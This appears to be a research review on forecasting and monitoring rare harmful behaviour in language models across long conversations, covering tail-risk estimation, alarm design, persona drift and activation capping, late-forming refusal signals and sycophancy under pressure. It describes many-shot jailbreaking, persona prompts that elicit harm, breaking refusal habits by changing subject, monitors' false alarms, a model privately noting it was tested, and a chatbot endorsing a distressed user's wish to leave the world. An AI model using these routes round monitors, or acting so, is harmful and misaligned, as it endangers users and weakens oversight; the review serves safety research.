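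The agreement in 19 out of 21 cases is also weaker evidence than agreement with the text a user would read would be. Huo and Johnson identified the observed flip from the model's activations, using the same kind of dot product that produced the prediction. They do report a separate check based on the meaning of whole sentences, and they acknowledge that the cases are unbalanced and not independent of one another.

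Both 2026 papers argue that the same mechanism operates in systems like ChatGPT, but the evidence is indirect. The February paper cites a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which 53% of 1,200 GPT-4o responses to risky prompts were harmful, and shows that some patterns in the results are compatible with the formula. Nobody outside OpenAI could calculate G and H for that model, so the formula yielded no numerical prediction for it. The approach is worth testing on current open models, but operators can't yet use it to predict when a modern chatbot will flip.

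### Forecasting rare behaviour across many queries

The most successful forecasts are of how bad the worst response will be when a model answers many more queries than its developer could test, not of the crossing point. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) starts from each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that a sampled answer to that query shows a specified behaviour. This probability can be above zero even for a query that has produced 1,000 refusals in a row.

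The researchers found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow regularly with the number of queries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the top query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.01% and the top query in 1,000 has one of 0.1%. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 9.2 and 6.9, so the second is three-quarters of the first. If the pattern continues, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies this logarithm by three-quarters again. The probability would be about 0.6% for the top query in 10,000 and about 2% for the top query in 100,000. A test with 1,000 queries can therefore give a forecast for 100,000.

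Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They plot the ten highest scores in the test set against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher, then fit a straight line and extend it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as record floods, gives some reason to expect a straight line for many distributions.

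They tried this on Claude models from 2024, with queries designed to obtain instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the test sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores were too low 72% of the time.

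A factor of ten is a wide margin, since it covers everything from 0.1% to 10% around a forecast of 1%. Across all settings, the forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were within one power of ten, the rest must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 3,000. These large errors mostly involved tiny probabilities, because the researchers measured the chance of one exact sentence.

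A smaller test, closer to real use, sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the researchers correctly predicted whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed 50%. In another test, which used multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, the average error was 5 percentage points. It rose to 14 points when no query in the test set had yet passed 50%, which is when a developer most needs the forecast.

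*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the method is typically biased towards predicting too much risk because it fits a line to only the few highest scores. This bias is useful for safety, and it helps to explain the 34%. The method estimates the level that one query in n exceeds, and the worst of n queries exceeds that level about 63% of the time, so a perfect estimate would be too low for the worst query in most deployments.

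The dangerous case is a test set that misses a rare kind of query that causes many failures. Suppose one query in 2,000 is of this kind. A test set of 900 queries has a 64% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment with 90,000 would contain about 45. A line fitted to a test set without these queries doesn't account for them, so the forecast is too low however well the line fits.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. At first, models often became more predictable by failing more. They then blocked any training signal that would increase a task's risk. The revised method greatly reduced forecast errors without harming performance in two tests, a game where a language model had to keep a password secret and a simple navigation task. Both experiments are small, and the researchers built the rare failures into them.

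Long conversations may be rare cases that a test set misses. If most test conversations are short, and one real conversation in 2,000 runs long enough to reach its crossing point, the forecast will be too low for the reason Schwarzer and Niekum describe. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and they did not test their method when this is false. The method can forecast how the risk grows from 900 conversations to 90,000 of the same kind, but not how it grows when each conversation goes from 10 turns to 100.

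### Using a less safe version of the model

Other methods estimate how likely a rare output is without waiting for it to appear. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compared two approaches for single-token outputs. One fits a distribution to the model's logits and extends it into the region where the rare output would occur. The other, importance sampling, worked better. It draws more heavily from inputs that make the output more common, then corrects the estimate for that bias.

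*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies importance sampling to full replies. The method creates unsafe versions of a model, samples harmful replies from them, and weights each reply by how likely the original model is to produce it. Its estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, it could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful reply.

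Logit-path extrapolation, a technique from 2026, also uses models in between the original and a version whose tendency to refuse has been removed. It mixes the logits of the two and samples from the mixture. When the original model's share is small, harmful replies are common enough to count easily. As that share increases, the logarithm of the rate of harmful replies falls in a roughly straight line, which the method extends to a share of 100%. If the rate is 10% at a share of 60% and 1% at 70%, the line predicts 0.1% at 80%, 0.01% at 90%, and 0.001% for the original model.

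This straight line follows partly from the mathematics. With only two possible answers, mixing the logits also mixes the log-odds, so L changes linearly with the share. When p is small, its logarithm is almost equal to L, so it changes almost linearly too. For full replies, which contain many tokens, the straight line is only an observation. It may not hold elsewhere, for example if the original model misbehaves in ways that the unsafe version rarely does.

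The first tests used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and harmful requests that it had refused 100 times out of 100. The aim was to identify which ones it would accept at least once in 100,000 attempts. Logit-path extrapolation matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer samples, and it beat importance sampling.

All of these methods can measure a probability too small to observe directly in a given context, but they don't predict how it will change as the context grows. An operator could try to predict this by using them to estimate the harmful probability after 1, 5 and 16 examples, when ordinary sampling would find almost nothing, and fitting the belief-dynamics formula to the results. Nobody seems to have tried this, and the forecast would still be uncertain, because the three curves agree up to 16 examples but cross zero at 70, 88 and 119.

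## Whether monitoring gives warning before a flip

Operators can use gradual change in two ways. Before deployment, they can forecast how much context would cause a flip by measuring the log-odds L in test conversations and estimating how much context would bring L to zero. They could then limit every conversation to less context than that. Or they can set an alarm that goes off when some quantity measured during a conversation passes a set level.

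Small errors can greatly change an estimate of the crossing point N*, but an alarm doesn't need that estimate. The three curves that cross zero at 70, 88 and 119 examples all have an L of −2.97 at 16 examples, so an alarm set at −3 would go off at the same moment for all three. The operator would then know that the harmful answer had become fairly likely, but not whether the crossing was 54, 72 or 103 examples away.

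### What a useful alarm needs

A useful alarm tracks a quantity that changes before the behaviour does, and goes off at a threshold the operator set in advance. It must rarely go off falsely, and it must give enough lead time, which is the amount of context or number of turns between the alarm and the event it warns of. The operator also needs a response that works.

Many tests of monitors don't measure whether the alarm comes before the failure. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) looks at failures that begin at a specific token, such as when a model gets stuck repeating itself. A monitor can judge the finished reply, detect the failure once it is under way, or warn of it before it begins. The usual scores give credit for flagging any part of the failure, so a monitor that reacts only when the problem is visible in the text can score as well as one that reacts earlier. The paper proposes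 marking where each failure begins and scoring the alarms before that point separately. It also proposes fixing the alarm threshold before the test, at the error rate the monitor will have in use, because a researcher who picks the threshold after seeing the results can make almost any monitor look better than it is.

False alarms matter because flips are probably rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is heading for a flip, and a monitor catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In 100,000 conversations it would catch 90 flips and raise 999 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alarms would be real. Repeated checks increase the number of false alarms. If each turn independently carried a 1% chance of one, the monitor would wrongly flag about 39% of harmless 50-turn conversations.

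The response to a warning has to suit the lead time. A program can discard a reply within a fraction of a second, but a human reviewer may need several minutes to read a conversation. The response can also do harm. Ending a conversation abruptly is a reasonable way to stop a coding agent, but it could be dangerous for a person in crisis.

### An alarm at log-odds of −3

In the running example, L passes −3 at the 16th example and reaches zero at about the 88th, so an alarm set at −3 gives about 72 examples of warning. Under greedy decoding, the warning is excellent, because the model keeps giving its usual answer until the 89th example. Under sampling, it comes rather late, because each answer already has a 4.9% chance of being harmful when the alarm goes off.

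The table compares several alarm levels under two assumptions: the model samples one answer before the first example and one after each new example, and its answers aren't added to the context.

| Alarm level (L) | Examples when it goes off | Chance that the next answer is harmful | Chance that an earlier answer was harmful | Examples left before the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 87 |
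| −4 | 6 | 1.9% | 5.9% | 82 |
| −3 | 16 | 4.9% | 32% | 72 |
| −2 | 32 | 12% | 82% | 56 |
| −1 | 56 | 27% | over 99% | 32 |

An alarm at −1 is 32 examples ahead of the crossing, but by then the model has almost certainly given a harmful answer. Operators who use sampling should therefore measure lead time to their tolerance threshold instead of to the crossing. The running example passes a 10% threshold at the 29th example, so an alarm at −3 gives 13 examples of warning. The same alarm gives one example of warning for a 5% threshold and comes 13 examples too late for a 1% threshold.

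The lead time also shrinks when a model learns faster from its context, as Llama-3.1-70B did. With γ at 4 instead of 1, the alarm would go off at the first example, but the chance of a harmful answer would already be 12% and the crossing would be only two examples away. Even a lead time of 72 examples gives no warning if a user pastes them all into a single message.

These calculations assume that the operator can measure L. For a Yes-or-No question, anyone with access to the logits can read it directly. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured rounding noise of about 0.084, which is close to what a single example adds to L near the 16th example. Noise of that size would typically move the alarm by about one example.

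For longer replies, the operator may have to sample many replies at each turn and count the harmful ones. With 16 examples in the context, a sample of 20 replies would contain no harmful ones 37% of the time. A sample of 100 would contain about five on average, compared with between two and three at 8 examples, but chance alone often shifts such counts by two. A sample of 1,000 would separate the two cases well, but generating that many hidden replies at every turn would be far too expensive for most products. This is one reason researchers look for signals in a model's activations that take less computation to monitor.

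### Drift away from the assistant persona

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a signal of this kind in three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. A chat model plays a helpful assistant by default. The researchers told each model to answer the same 240 questions in 275 other roles, such as a poet, a ghost or a consultant. They averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the average across roles from the average for the default assistant. The difference is a direction in the model's activations, which they call the Assistant Axis. The dot product of a reply's activations with this axis measures how much the model is acting like its default assistant.

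The researchers then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with another AI model playing the user. For each model and each simulated user, they ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant end of the axis when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one conversation, a simulated user in distress became attached to Llama 3.3 70B. The model's projection fell slowly, and it eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

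Much of this seems to come from the user, although it looks like the gradual change an alarm needs. Lu and colleagues tried to predict each reply's projection from the user's latest message alone. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the projection, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. The slow decline in the Llama conversation may therefore mostly reflect messages that became steadily more emotional. If so, one very different message could move the projection a long way with no earlier decline to warn of it.

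The researchers also tested whether the projection in one turn predicts harm in the next. They created 2,750 opening turns by combining roles with unrelated questions, then followed each with 440 harmful questions. Models that were further from the assistant in the first turn tended to give more harmful replies in the second, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The projection therefore gives advance warning, but it explains only about 15% to 27% of the variation in harm. The angel and demon roles, for example, are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful replies.

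Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful replies, so an alarm based on the projection might miss few of them. But it would probably go off during a lot of harmless role-play. Lu and colleagues suggest real-time monitoring as future work, and their experiments don't provide a false-alarm rate.

They did test a response that needs no lead time. Activation capping changes the activations at certain layers whenever the projection falls too low:

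new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations, v is the axis scaled to a length of one, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. Suppose τ is 10. If the projection h·v is 7, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3 × v and raises the projection to 10. If the projection is 12, the minimum is zero, so h stays the same.

The researchers set τ near the assistant's typical value and applied the cap at every token, in 8 of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested it on 1,100 prompts that assign the model a persona to elicit harmful replies. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of general ability. In the replayed conversation, the capped Llama's reply acknowledged the user's distress and suggested seeking contact with other people.

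The cap is a promising but incomplete safeguard. Without it, the persona prompts succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction would still leave a success rate of roughly 26% to 35%. The researchers also chose the layers and τ based on results from these same tests, so capping may work less well on new prompts.

### Features that rise before a switch

Some sudden changes have a precursor that lasts only a few tokens. Multilingual models occasionally slip into the wrong language mid-reply, for example by using Chinese words in an English answer. In *SASFT*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features. Many of these features respond to something fairly specific, and in each model they found one that responds to Chinese text.

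They collected replies that had unexpectedly switched to Chinese, lined them up at the first Chinese token, and averaged the feature's strength at each position. In all five models, the average rose gradually over the tokens before the switch. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen team on a set of tools of this kind, presents the same analysis and suggests that a high value may be a precursor of a switch.

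The feature also seems to help cause the switch. When the researchers subtracted it from the activations at the last token before the switch, the models switched to Chinese less often. Subtracting the feature for English made little difference. These results suggest that even one token of warning is enough for an automatic response. However, the researchers knew where to intervene because they had already seen where each reply switched, information that a real monitor would not have.

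The analysis also can't give a false-alarm rate, because the averages include only replies that switched. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models used unexpected Chinese in about 0.5% to 1.2% of replies. Suppose 1% of replies switch to Chinese, and the feature reaches the alarm level in all of those and in 5% of the others. Only about one alarm in six would then be real. As in the persona experiments, the averaging could also hide sudden jumps in single replies.

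Deng and colleagues got more practical value from the feature by penalising high values of it during training, in replies that should have been in another language. This reduced unexpected switches by more than half in most cases. A developer who understands a precursor this well may not need it as a warning, because they can train against it.

In *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) found a similar build-up when small open models listed animals. The models tend to name several animals from one category, such as sea animals, before switching to another. The researchers used a tool that estimates, from a model's middle layers, which words it is inclined to produce. Before a switch, words for the new category, such as "water", became more active. Words for unrelated categories usually did too, though less strongly, and fell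 back only at the switch. A monitor could therefore detect a coming switch more easily than it could predict the new category.

These signals appear within a single reply, so only an automatic system could act on them in time. They show that some changes in behaviour have internal precursors. But switching languages or moving from sharks to cats is much simpler than abandoning a safety rule, and the models were small.

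### Failures that gave no warning

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, ran the most direct test of early warning, and the results were discouraging. He gave three models 100-turn conversations in which they had to track something, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses. Each turn reported new events and asked a question with an exact answer. The models were GPT-4o mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, all well behind the current leaders.

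On average, the models got roughly 60% of the first five questions right, but only about 10% of those after turn 20. Accuracy fell even in conversations where the questions didn't get harder. When Şenol replaced the conversation history with a correct summary of the current state, accuracy over the last 80 turns averaged between 65% and 71%. The questions alone therefore can't explain the drop, though the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a long history from that of the models' own earlier mistakes.

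Operators usually can't measure accuracy because they don't have the right answers, so Şenol tested three measures that don't require them. Consistency is how often repeated answers to the same question agree, coherence is the absence of contradictions between neighbouring reasoning steps, and stability is how similar the wording of repeated replies is. Between the first five turns and the last 20, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08, but its coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47, and its stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Consistency fell mostly after accuracy had already fallen, and it rose between turns 6 and 15 while accuracy halved.

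A model that has the wrong stock figure can reason from it coherently and give the same wrong answer every time, so a dashboard measuring coherence and consistency would have looked normal throughout.

Şenol counted a signal as an early warning only if it set off an alarm before an accuracy alarm would have gone off in the same conversation, kept false alarms under control, and worked across models. No signal he tested met all three criteria. For one model, a rule based on coherence flagged 11 of the 18 conversations in which the questions got harder, but also 6 of the 12 in which the difficulty stayed the same. For another model, it flagged 16 of 18 and 3 of 12. In a later analysis with a different detector, the coherence alarm came before the accuracy alarm in 3 of the 5 GPT-4o mini conversations where both went off, but in only 1 of 9 for the other two models.

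A separate experiment with 48 short maths problems had the same result. Keeping GPT-4o mini's earlier replies in the context lowered its final success rate from 90% to 69%, but none of the three measures had a detectable relationship with which problems the model would fail.

Part of the difficulty is statistical. Suppose a monitor could somehow see whether each answer was right, and raised an alarm when average accuracy over the last W turns fell too low. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching the change, the drop in accuracy must be at least:

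(1.645 × s0 + 0.84 × s1) / √(m × W)

Here m is the number of conversations that the monitor averages over, and s0 and s1 are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong answer before and after the drop. If accuracy starts at 80% and W is 20, the monitor can detect only drops of about 24 percentage points or more from one conversation. Averaging six conversations lowers the smallest detectable drop to 10 points, and averaging 18 lowers it to 5. These figures are for a single check. If the monitor checks at 67 turns and keeps the same overall rate of false alarms, the minimum for one conversation rises to about 38 points.

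For this reason, Şenol recommends monitoring many conversations together. This could reveal a fault that affects all of them at about the same turn, such as one caused by shared instructions. It would be much less useful for finding the one conversation in 1,000 that is about to flip.

Şenol's results are strong evidence against relying on how consistent or coherent a model's replies look. They are much weaker evidence against an alarm based on the log-odds, because he didn't track the log-odds of any specific behaviour. The statistical limit comes from reducing each turn to right or wrong. Reading L directly can distinguish −6 from −3 in one turn, even though at least 95% of sampled answers are harmless at both values. Şenol also didn't test measures of the model's uncertainty about its next token. The collapse began at the first turn, so his detectors had no normal period to compare it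 with. The main versions of the detectors could not raise an alarm before turn 40, and by then the model had lost most of its accuracy.

The text of a conversation may contain little early evidence of a coming failure. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) had three language models reread failed conversations and failed AI agent runs, and rate how relevant each turn was to the failure. Depending on the dataset, only 5% to 11% of turns were highly relevant, and the first of these came, on average, between 59% and 84% of the way through. A monitor that reads only the text might therefore find little evidence until after the halfway point.

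Baidya and colleagues trained a small monitor on past conversations with known outcomes. Its best accuracy ranged from 68% for conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to charity, to 95% for agents doing tasks in a simulated home. Operators can choose how much accuracy to give up for an earlier alarm. The monitor costs less than a thousandth as much per decision as asking GPT-5.2 to judge each turn. Such monitors can learn the typical signs of failure, but they need a record of earlier failures of the same kind, and nobody has that record for a new kind of failure.

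### Refusal signals that form late

A signal inside the model might appear before any sign in the text, but for refusals it seems to appear only just before the reply. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from a model's activations whether it would finally refuse or comply. The probes covered 20 positions between the start of the user's request and the end of the prompt.

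The probes were weak over most of the prompt and improved sharply near its end. By the first token of the model's thinking, their AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen refusal higher than a randomly chosen compliant reply, so 0.5 is guessing. The same test using only the first word of the thinking was close to guessing, which shows that the information was in the activations but not yet in the text.

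This is useful for blocking harmful replies because the probes' predictions are available before the model starts its answer, and the outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the thinking. However, when the probes had to classify each reply as a refusal or as compliant, their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on the two kinds of reply) was only 76% to 88%. At those error rates, running the alarm on every request would interrupt far too many harmless conversations.

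The finding gives less reason to expect warning several turns ahead. If the decision to refuse forms only as the model finishes reading a request, reading the activations halfway through would reveal little about that decision. But the study used single requests rather than conversations, so it doesn't show whether a model's general readiness to refuse declines gradually over many turns.

An operator could look for such a decline without waiting for a real harmful request. After each turn, a program could copy the conversation, add a standard test request to the copy, and measure the probability of a refusal. The alarm would then have a value to track at every turn, much like L in the persona experiments. But this method requires extra computation, and someone has to choose the test request.

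### Knowing which behaviour to watch

L compares two named behaviours, so an alarm on L covers only failures someone thought of in advance. A monitor that tracks whether a chatbot would encourage suicide might not raise an alarm when the chatbot reinforces a user's delusions. Tracking more behaviours improves coverage, but each additional alarm produces false alarms of its own.

General measures don't need the list, but they are less precise. In the case studies by Lu and colleagues, models drifted in the same direction along the Assistant Axis whether they were reinforcing delusions, encouraging isolation or endorsing suicidal thoughts. One alarm could have covered all three, but an operator can't tell from a low projection which is happening, or whether anything harmful is happening.

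Detectors that need no examples of the failure also tend to be less accurate. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons in open models by what activates them and how they affect the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Developers can therefore expect to monitor most accurately for harms they have already seen.

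Another approach is to translate activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training favours informative descriptions because omitting important information makes the reconstruction worse. In Anthropic's pre-release examination of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. Nobody had to tell the method beforehand to look for that. But people conducting an audit have time to study the descriptions and check them with other methods, while an alarm has to turn them into a decision within seconds.

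Monitors that read activations are increasingly needed because models' written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how they reach their answers. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic already runs monitors in production that build on translating activations into text, but Lindsey's team judges them not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

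## How fast the threshold is crossed and whether the model returns

The log-odds L can rise smoothly with the amount of context and still cross zero between one turn and the next, because a single turn can contain a lot of context. In the running example, the model gives the persona's answer 0.25% of the time with no examples. If a user sends one message containing 200 examples, L rises from −6 to 2.3 and the probability to 91%. An operator who measures once per turn would see only the values before and after that message.

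The table shows how the size of the messages affects what the operator sees.

| Examples per message | Message that takes L past zero | Probability before that message | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89th | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| 10 | 9th | 44% | 51% |
| 50 | 2nd | 23% | 58% |
| 200 | 1st | 0.25% | 91% |

The curve is the same in every row, but the sender of the messages decides how much of it the operator can observe. Many-shot jailbreaking exploits this by putting all its examples in one prompt.

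The operator can still measure L after a message arrives and before the model replies, and block the reply if L is too high. This works as well for 200 examples as for one, but it gives no advance warning. A forecast is less useful here because it predicts how many examples a flip would take, not how many the next message will contain. Limiting messages to 10 examples would give the operator eight readings before the crossing, although a short message can also cause a large change.

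*Lost with a Map* (2026) suggests how much one part of a conversation can matter by testing eight models on dialogues in which people state details and later update some of them. In one experiment, it swapped the source of a detail for its counterpart from a matching dialogue with a different value. The log-odds of the new value over the old one rose by between 6.55 and 14.22, depending on the model, and changed sign in every model. For comparison, 200 examples add 8.3 to L in the running example. A new message that contradicts an old one might have a smaller effect, because the old one would still be in the context. Developers can't simply train large steps away, because a useful model has to respond strongly when someone corrects a name or a date.

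### Abrupt shifts between prompts

Medical researchers use survival analysis to study how long patients live. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, used it to study how long language models stick to a correct answer under pressure. They asked nine models 700 questions on 39 subjects and followed each correct answer with up to eight challenges, such as "Are you sure?", an insult, or a claim to be an expert who knows the answer is wrong. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, all now well behind the leading models.

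The main quantity is the hazard, h, which is the probability that a model fails at a given turn if it hasn't failed already. The probability of getting through t turns is then:

S(t) = (1 − h at turn 1) × (1 − h at turn 2) × ... × (1 − h at turn t)

With a hazard of 10% at every turn, for example, 43% of conversations would get through all eight.

Li and colleagues used another model to turn each prompt into a vector that represents its meaning. The drift between two prompts is one minus the cosine similarity of their vectors, so it is zero for identical prompts and about one for unrelated ones. Cumulative drift is the sum of these values up to the current turn.

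Abrupt shifts between consecutive prompts sharply raised the risk of failure. For GPT-4o, each unit of this drift multiplied the hazard by about 4.7. Cumulative drift seemed to delay failure. In a separate version of the analysis that estimates time to failure directly, it lengthened that time by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6, depending on the model. Li and colleagues suggest that models adapt to gradual changes in a conversation.

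The evidence that cumulative drift protects models is weak. A conversation that fails at the second turn has no time to accumulate drift, so high cumulative drift may be a result of lasting longer, not the cause. In the same study, the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift had a median survival of only 4.2 turns, compared with at least 7.8 for low-risk conversations, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

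The result for abrupt shifts is more plausible, but a change in the kind of pressure, rather than the abruptness, may have caused the failure. All the challenges came from eight templates, so a large shift in meaning usually also meant a different kind of pressure, such as going from mild doubt to proposing a specific wrong answer.

"Failure" in this study meant the first wrong answer to a question that the model had originally answered correctly. Giving in on a point of accounting is different from helping with a cyberattack, which developers specifically train models to refuse, so the study is only weak evidence about harmful behaviour. It does fit the finding by Lu and colleagues that how far a model is from its usual assistant persona depends mostly on the user's latest message.

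Li and colleagues also used their analysis to build an alarm and tested it on 140 conversations, 88 of which ended in failure. The alarm went off before the failure in 76% of those 88, typically two turns ahead, and it also went off in 19% of the conversations that didn't fail. That is a respectable result when most conversations fail. But at the same rates, if only one conversation in 1,000 failed, only about one alarm in 250 would precede a failure.

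### When the evidence suddenly changes

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) examined a sudden change of input in a much simpler setting. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B, a tiny model without chat training, 1,000 random numbers with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, followed by numbers with a mean of 700 and the same standard deviation. The model gives a probability to every whole number from 0 to 999, so they could calculate the mean and spread of its prediction for each next number.

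The predicted mean moved quickly to 700. The spread became much wider and took about 300 tokens to return to its true value, so the model was highly uncertain for a time between two fairly confident states.

The model's mean adjusted far faster than that of an ideal observer who assumes all the numbers come from one source. After 100 new numbers, that observer would still predict (1,000 × 300 + 100 × 700) / 1,100, or about 336. The model evidently gives recent numbers much more weight than older ones. If conversations work similarly, a long harmless history will do little to protect against a sudden change. The belief-dynamics formula can't describe this because it counts examples and ignores their order.

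In another test, the mean alternated between 300 and 700 every 1,000 numbers, and the model adjusted faster at later changes than at earlier ones. A chatbot's behaviour might therefore be easier to shift a second time in the same conversation, although nobody seems to have tested this.

A monitor might also be able to use the period of uncertainty, but it starts only after the input has changed. Lists of random numbers are very unlike conversations, so these results are best treated as hypotheses about chatbots.

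### Whether a flip reverses

A flip leaves the weights unchanged, so deleting the context that caused it always restores the original probabilities. But people are more likely to tell the model to ignore what came before than to delete it.

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested how well this works. A simulated user argued for the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, more insistently each time, and then withdrew the pressure in one of several ways. Shnaidman compared the probability of the wrong answer afterwards with its probability in a clean context. The tests covered all 14 combinations of seven open models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and two sets of 500 questions.

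| What happens after the pressure | Combinations restored, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| The user asks the model to ignore the pressure | 2 |
| The user admits to being wrong | 2 |
| A system instruction tells the model to disregard the pressure | 2 |
| The model has to check its own answer | 3 |
| A neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 |
| A reconstruction of the facts of the task replaces it | 12 |
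| The operator removes the whole exchange | 14 |

The strict standard for success required, among other things, that the average probability of the wrong answer return to within 2.5 percentage points of its original value, so the verbal methods often helped without counting as a success. How much they helped varied widely. On one set of questions, the average probability that Qwen2.5-7B gave to the wrong answer rose from 10% to 93% under pressure and fell back to 11% when the user asked for a reset. On the other set, Mistral-7B's rose from 9% to 92% and then fell only to 75%.

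In five of the worst combinations, a reset request alone left the wrong answer 46 points more likely than in a clean context. Also deleting the most insistent message reduced this gap to 41 points, deleting the next strongest reduced it to 28, and deleting all the pressuring messages reduced it to almost zero. This is what we would expect if the model treats context as evidence, because a reset request adds evidence against the wrong answer but doesn't remove the arguments for it.

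Strong evidence can outweigh the earlier messages in a conversation. When Shnaidman added trusted information and kept the whole conversation, average accuracy rose from 37% to 93%. But this information came from the benchmark's reference answers, which a real operator wouldn't have.

### How a model's answers add to the evidence

The conversations in Shnaidman's tests also contained the model's own replies, so part of the lasting effect may come from the model staying consistent with what it had already said. The running example has so far left the model's answers out of the context.

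Suppose instead that the model's answers join the context, that each persona answer adds one example and each usual answer cancels one, and that the operator uses greedy decoding. With 88 examples, the model gives its usual answer, which leaves the equivalent of 87. After 60 questions, 28 are left, and the probability of the persona's answer has fallen to 10%. With 89 examples, the model gives the persona's answer, which makes 90. After 60 questions, there are 149, and the probability has risen to 80%. One extra example therefore barely changes the probability at first but changes it greatly later. Under sampling, the first few answers would depend largely on chance and could push the conversation either way, much as a forking token can within a single reply.

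In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's behaviour in one turn predicts its behaviour in the next. They gave three open models series of similar questions and recorded whether each reply was a refusal. On one set of sensitive requests, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% after a compliant reply, a difference of 57 percentage points. The difference was 59 points on another set, but smaller for sycophancy (14 and 33 points on two sets) and factual errors (12 and 13 points).

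Most of the difference for refusals may come from the similarity of neighbouring questions rather than from self-reinforcement, because a request that deserved a refusal often followed another that did. To check this, Simhi and colleagues kept the question the same and compared cases where Llama-3.1-8B had or had not refused in the previous turn. The differences fell to about 17 and 5 points. The check used one model and only questions that it sometimes, but not always, refused, so these figures aren't fully comparable with the raw ones. Still, it suggests self-reinforcement is real but much weaker than it appears in the raw figures.

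The effect also appears in larger models. For GPT-5, the difference was 23 points on one set of sycophancy questions and 5 on the other, and for Claude Opus 4.5 it was 40 and −1. The researchers didn't test refusals in these two models because the companies' own filters would have interfered. In the open models, the effect mostly disappeared when the questions were in random order, so changing the subject may weaken good habits as well as bad ones. For example, a model that has just refused is more likely to refuse again, and an attacker could try to break that pattern by talking about something else first.

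### Drift that settles and attractor states

Self-reinforcement could make a model keep drifting from its original behaviour. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift usually settles at a stable level instead. At each turn, they measured how much a model's next-token probabilities differed from GPT-4.1's, using the KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. In one task, the models rewrote a passage under fixed rules for eight turns while the user kept asking for style changes that conflicted with the rules. In another, the models played customers with a fixed goal. The divergence went up and down but did not keep growing.

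The researchers then fitted a straight line to the change from one turn to the next:

change in D = a + b × D + noise

Here D is the divergence, and its expected change is zero at the equilibrium, −a/b. If b is negative, D tends to fall when it is above the equilibrium and rise when it is below. For Llama-3.1-8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so the equilibrium was 20.4.

A negative b is weak evidence that anything pulls the model back. If D were just noise around a fixed average, an unusually high value would still tend to come before a lower one, and b would be about −1. The estimates for Llama-3.1-70B were −1.05 and −1.01, almost exactly what noise alone would produce. The evidence better supports the simpler claim that drift did not build up in these short conversations.

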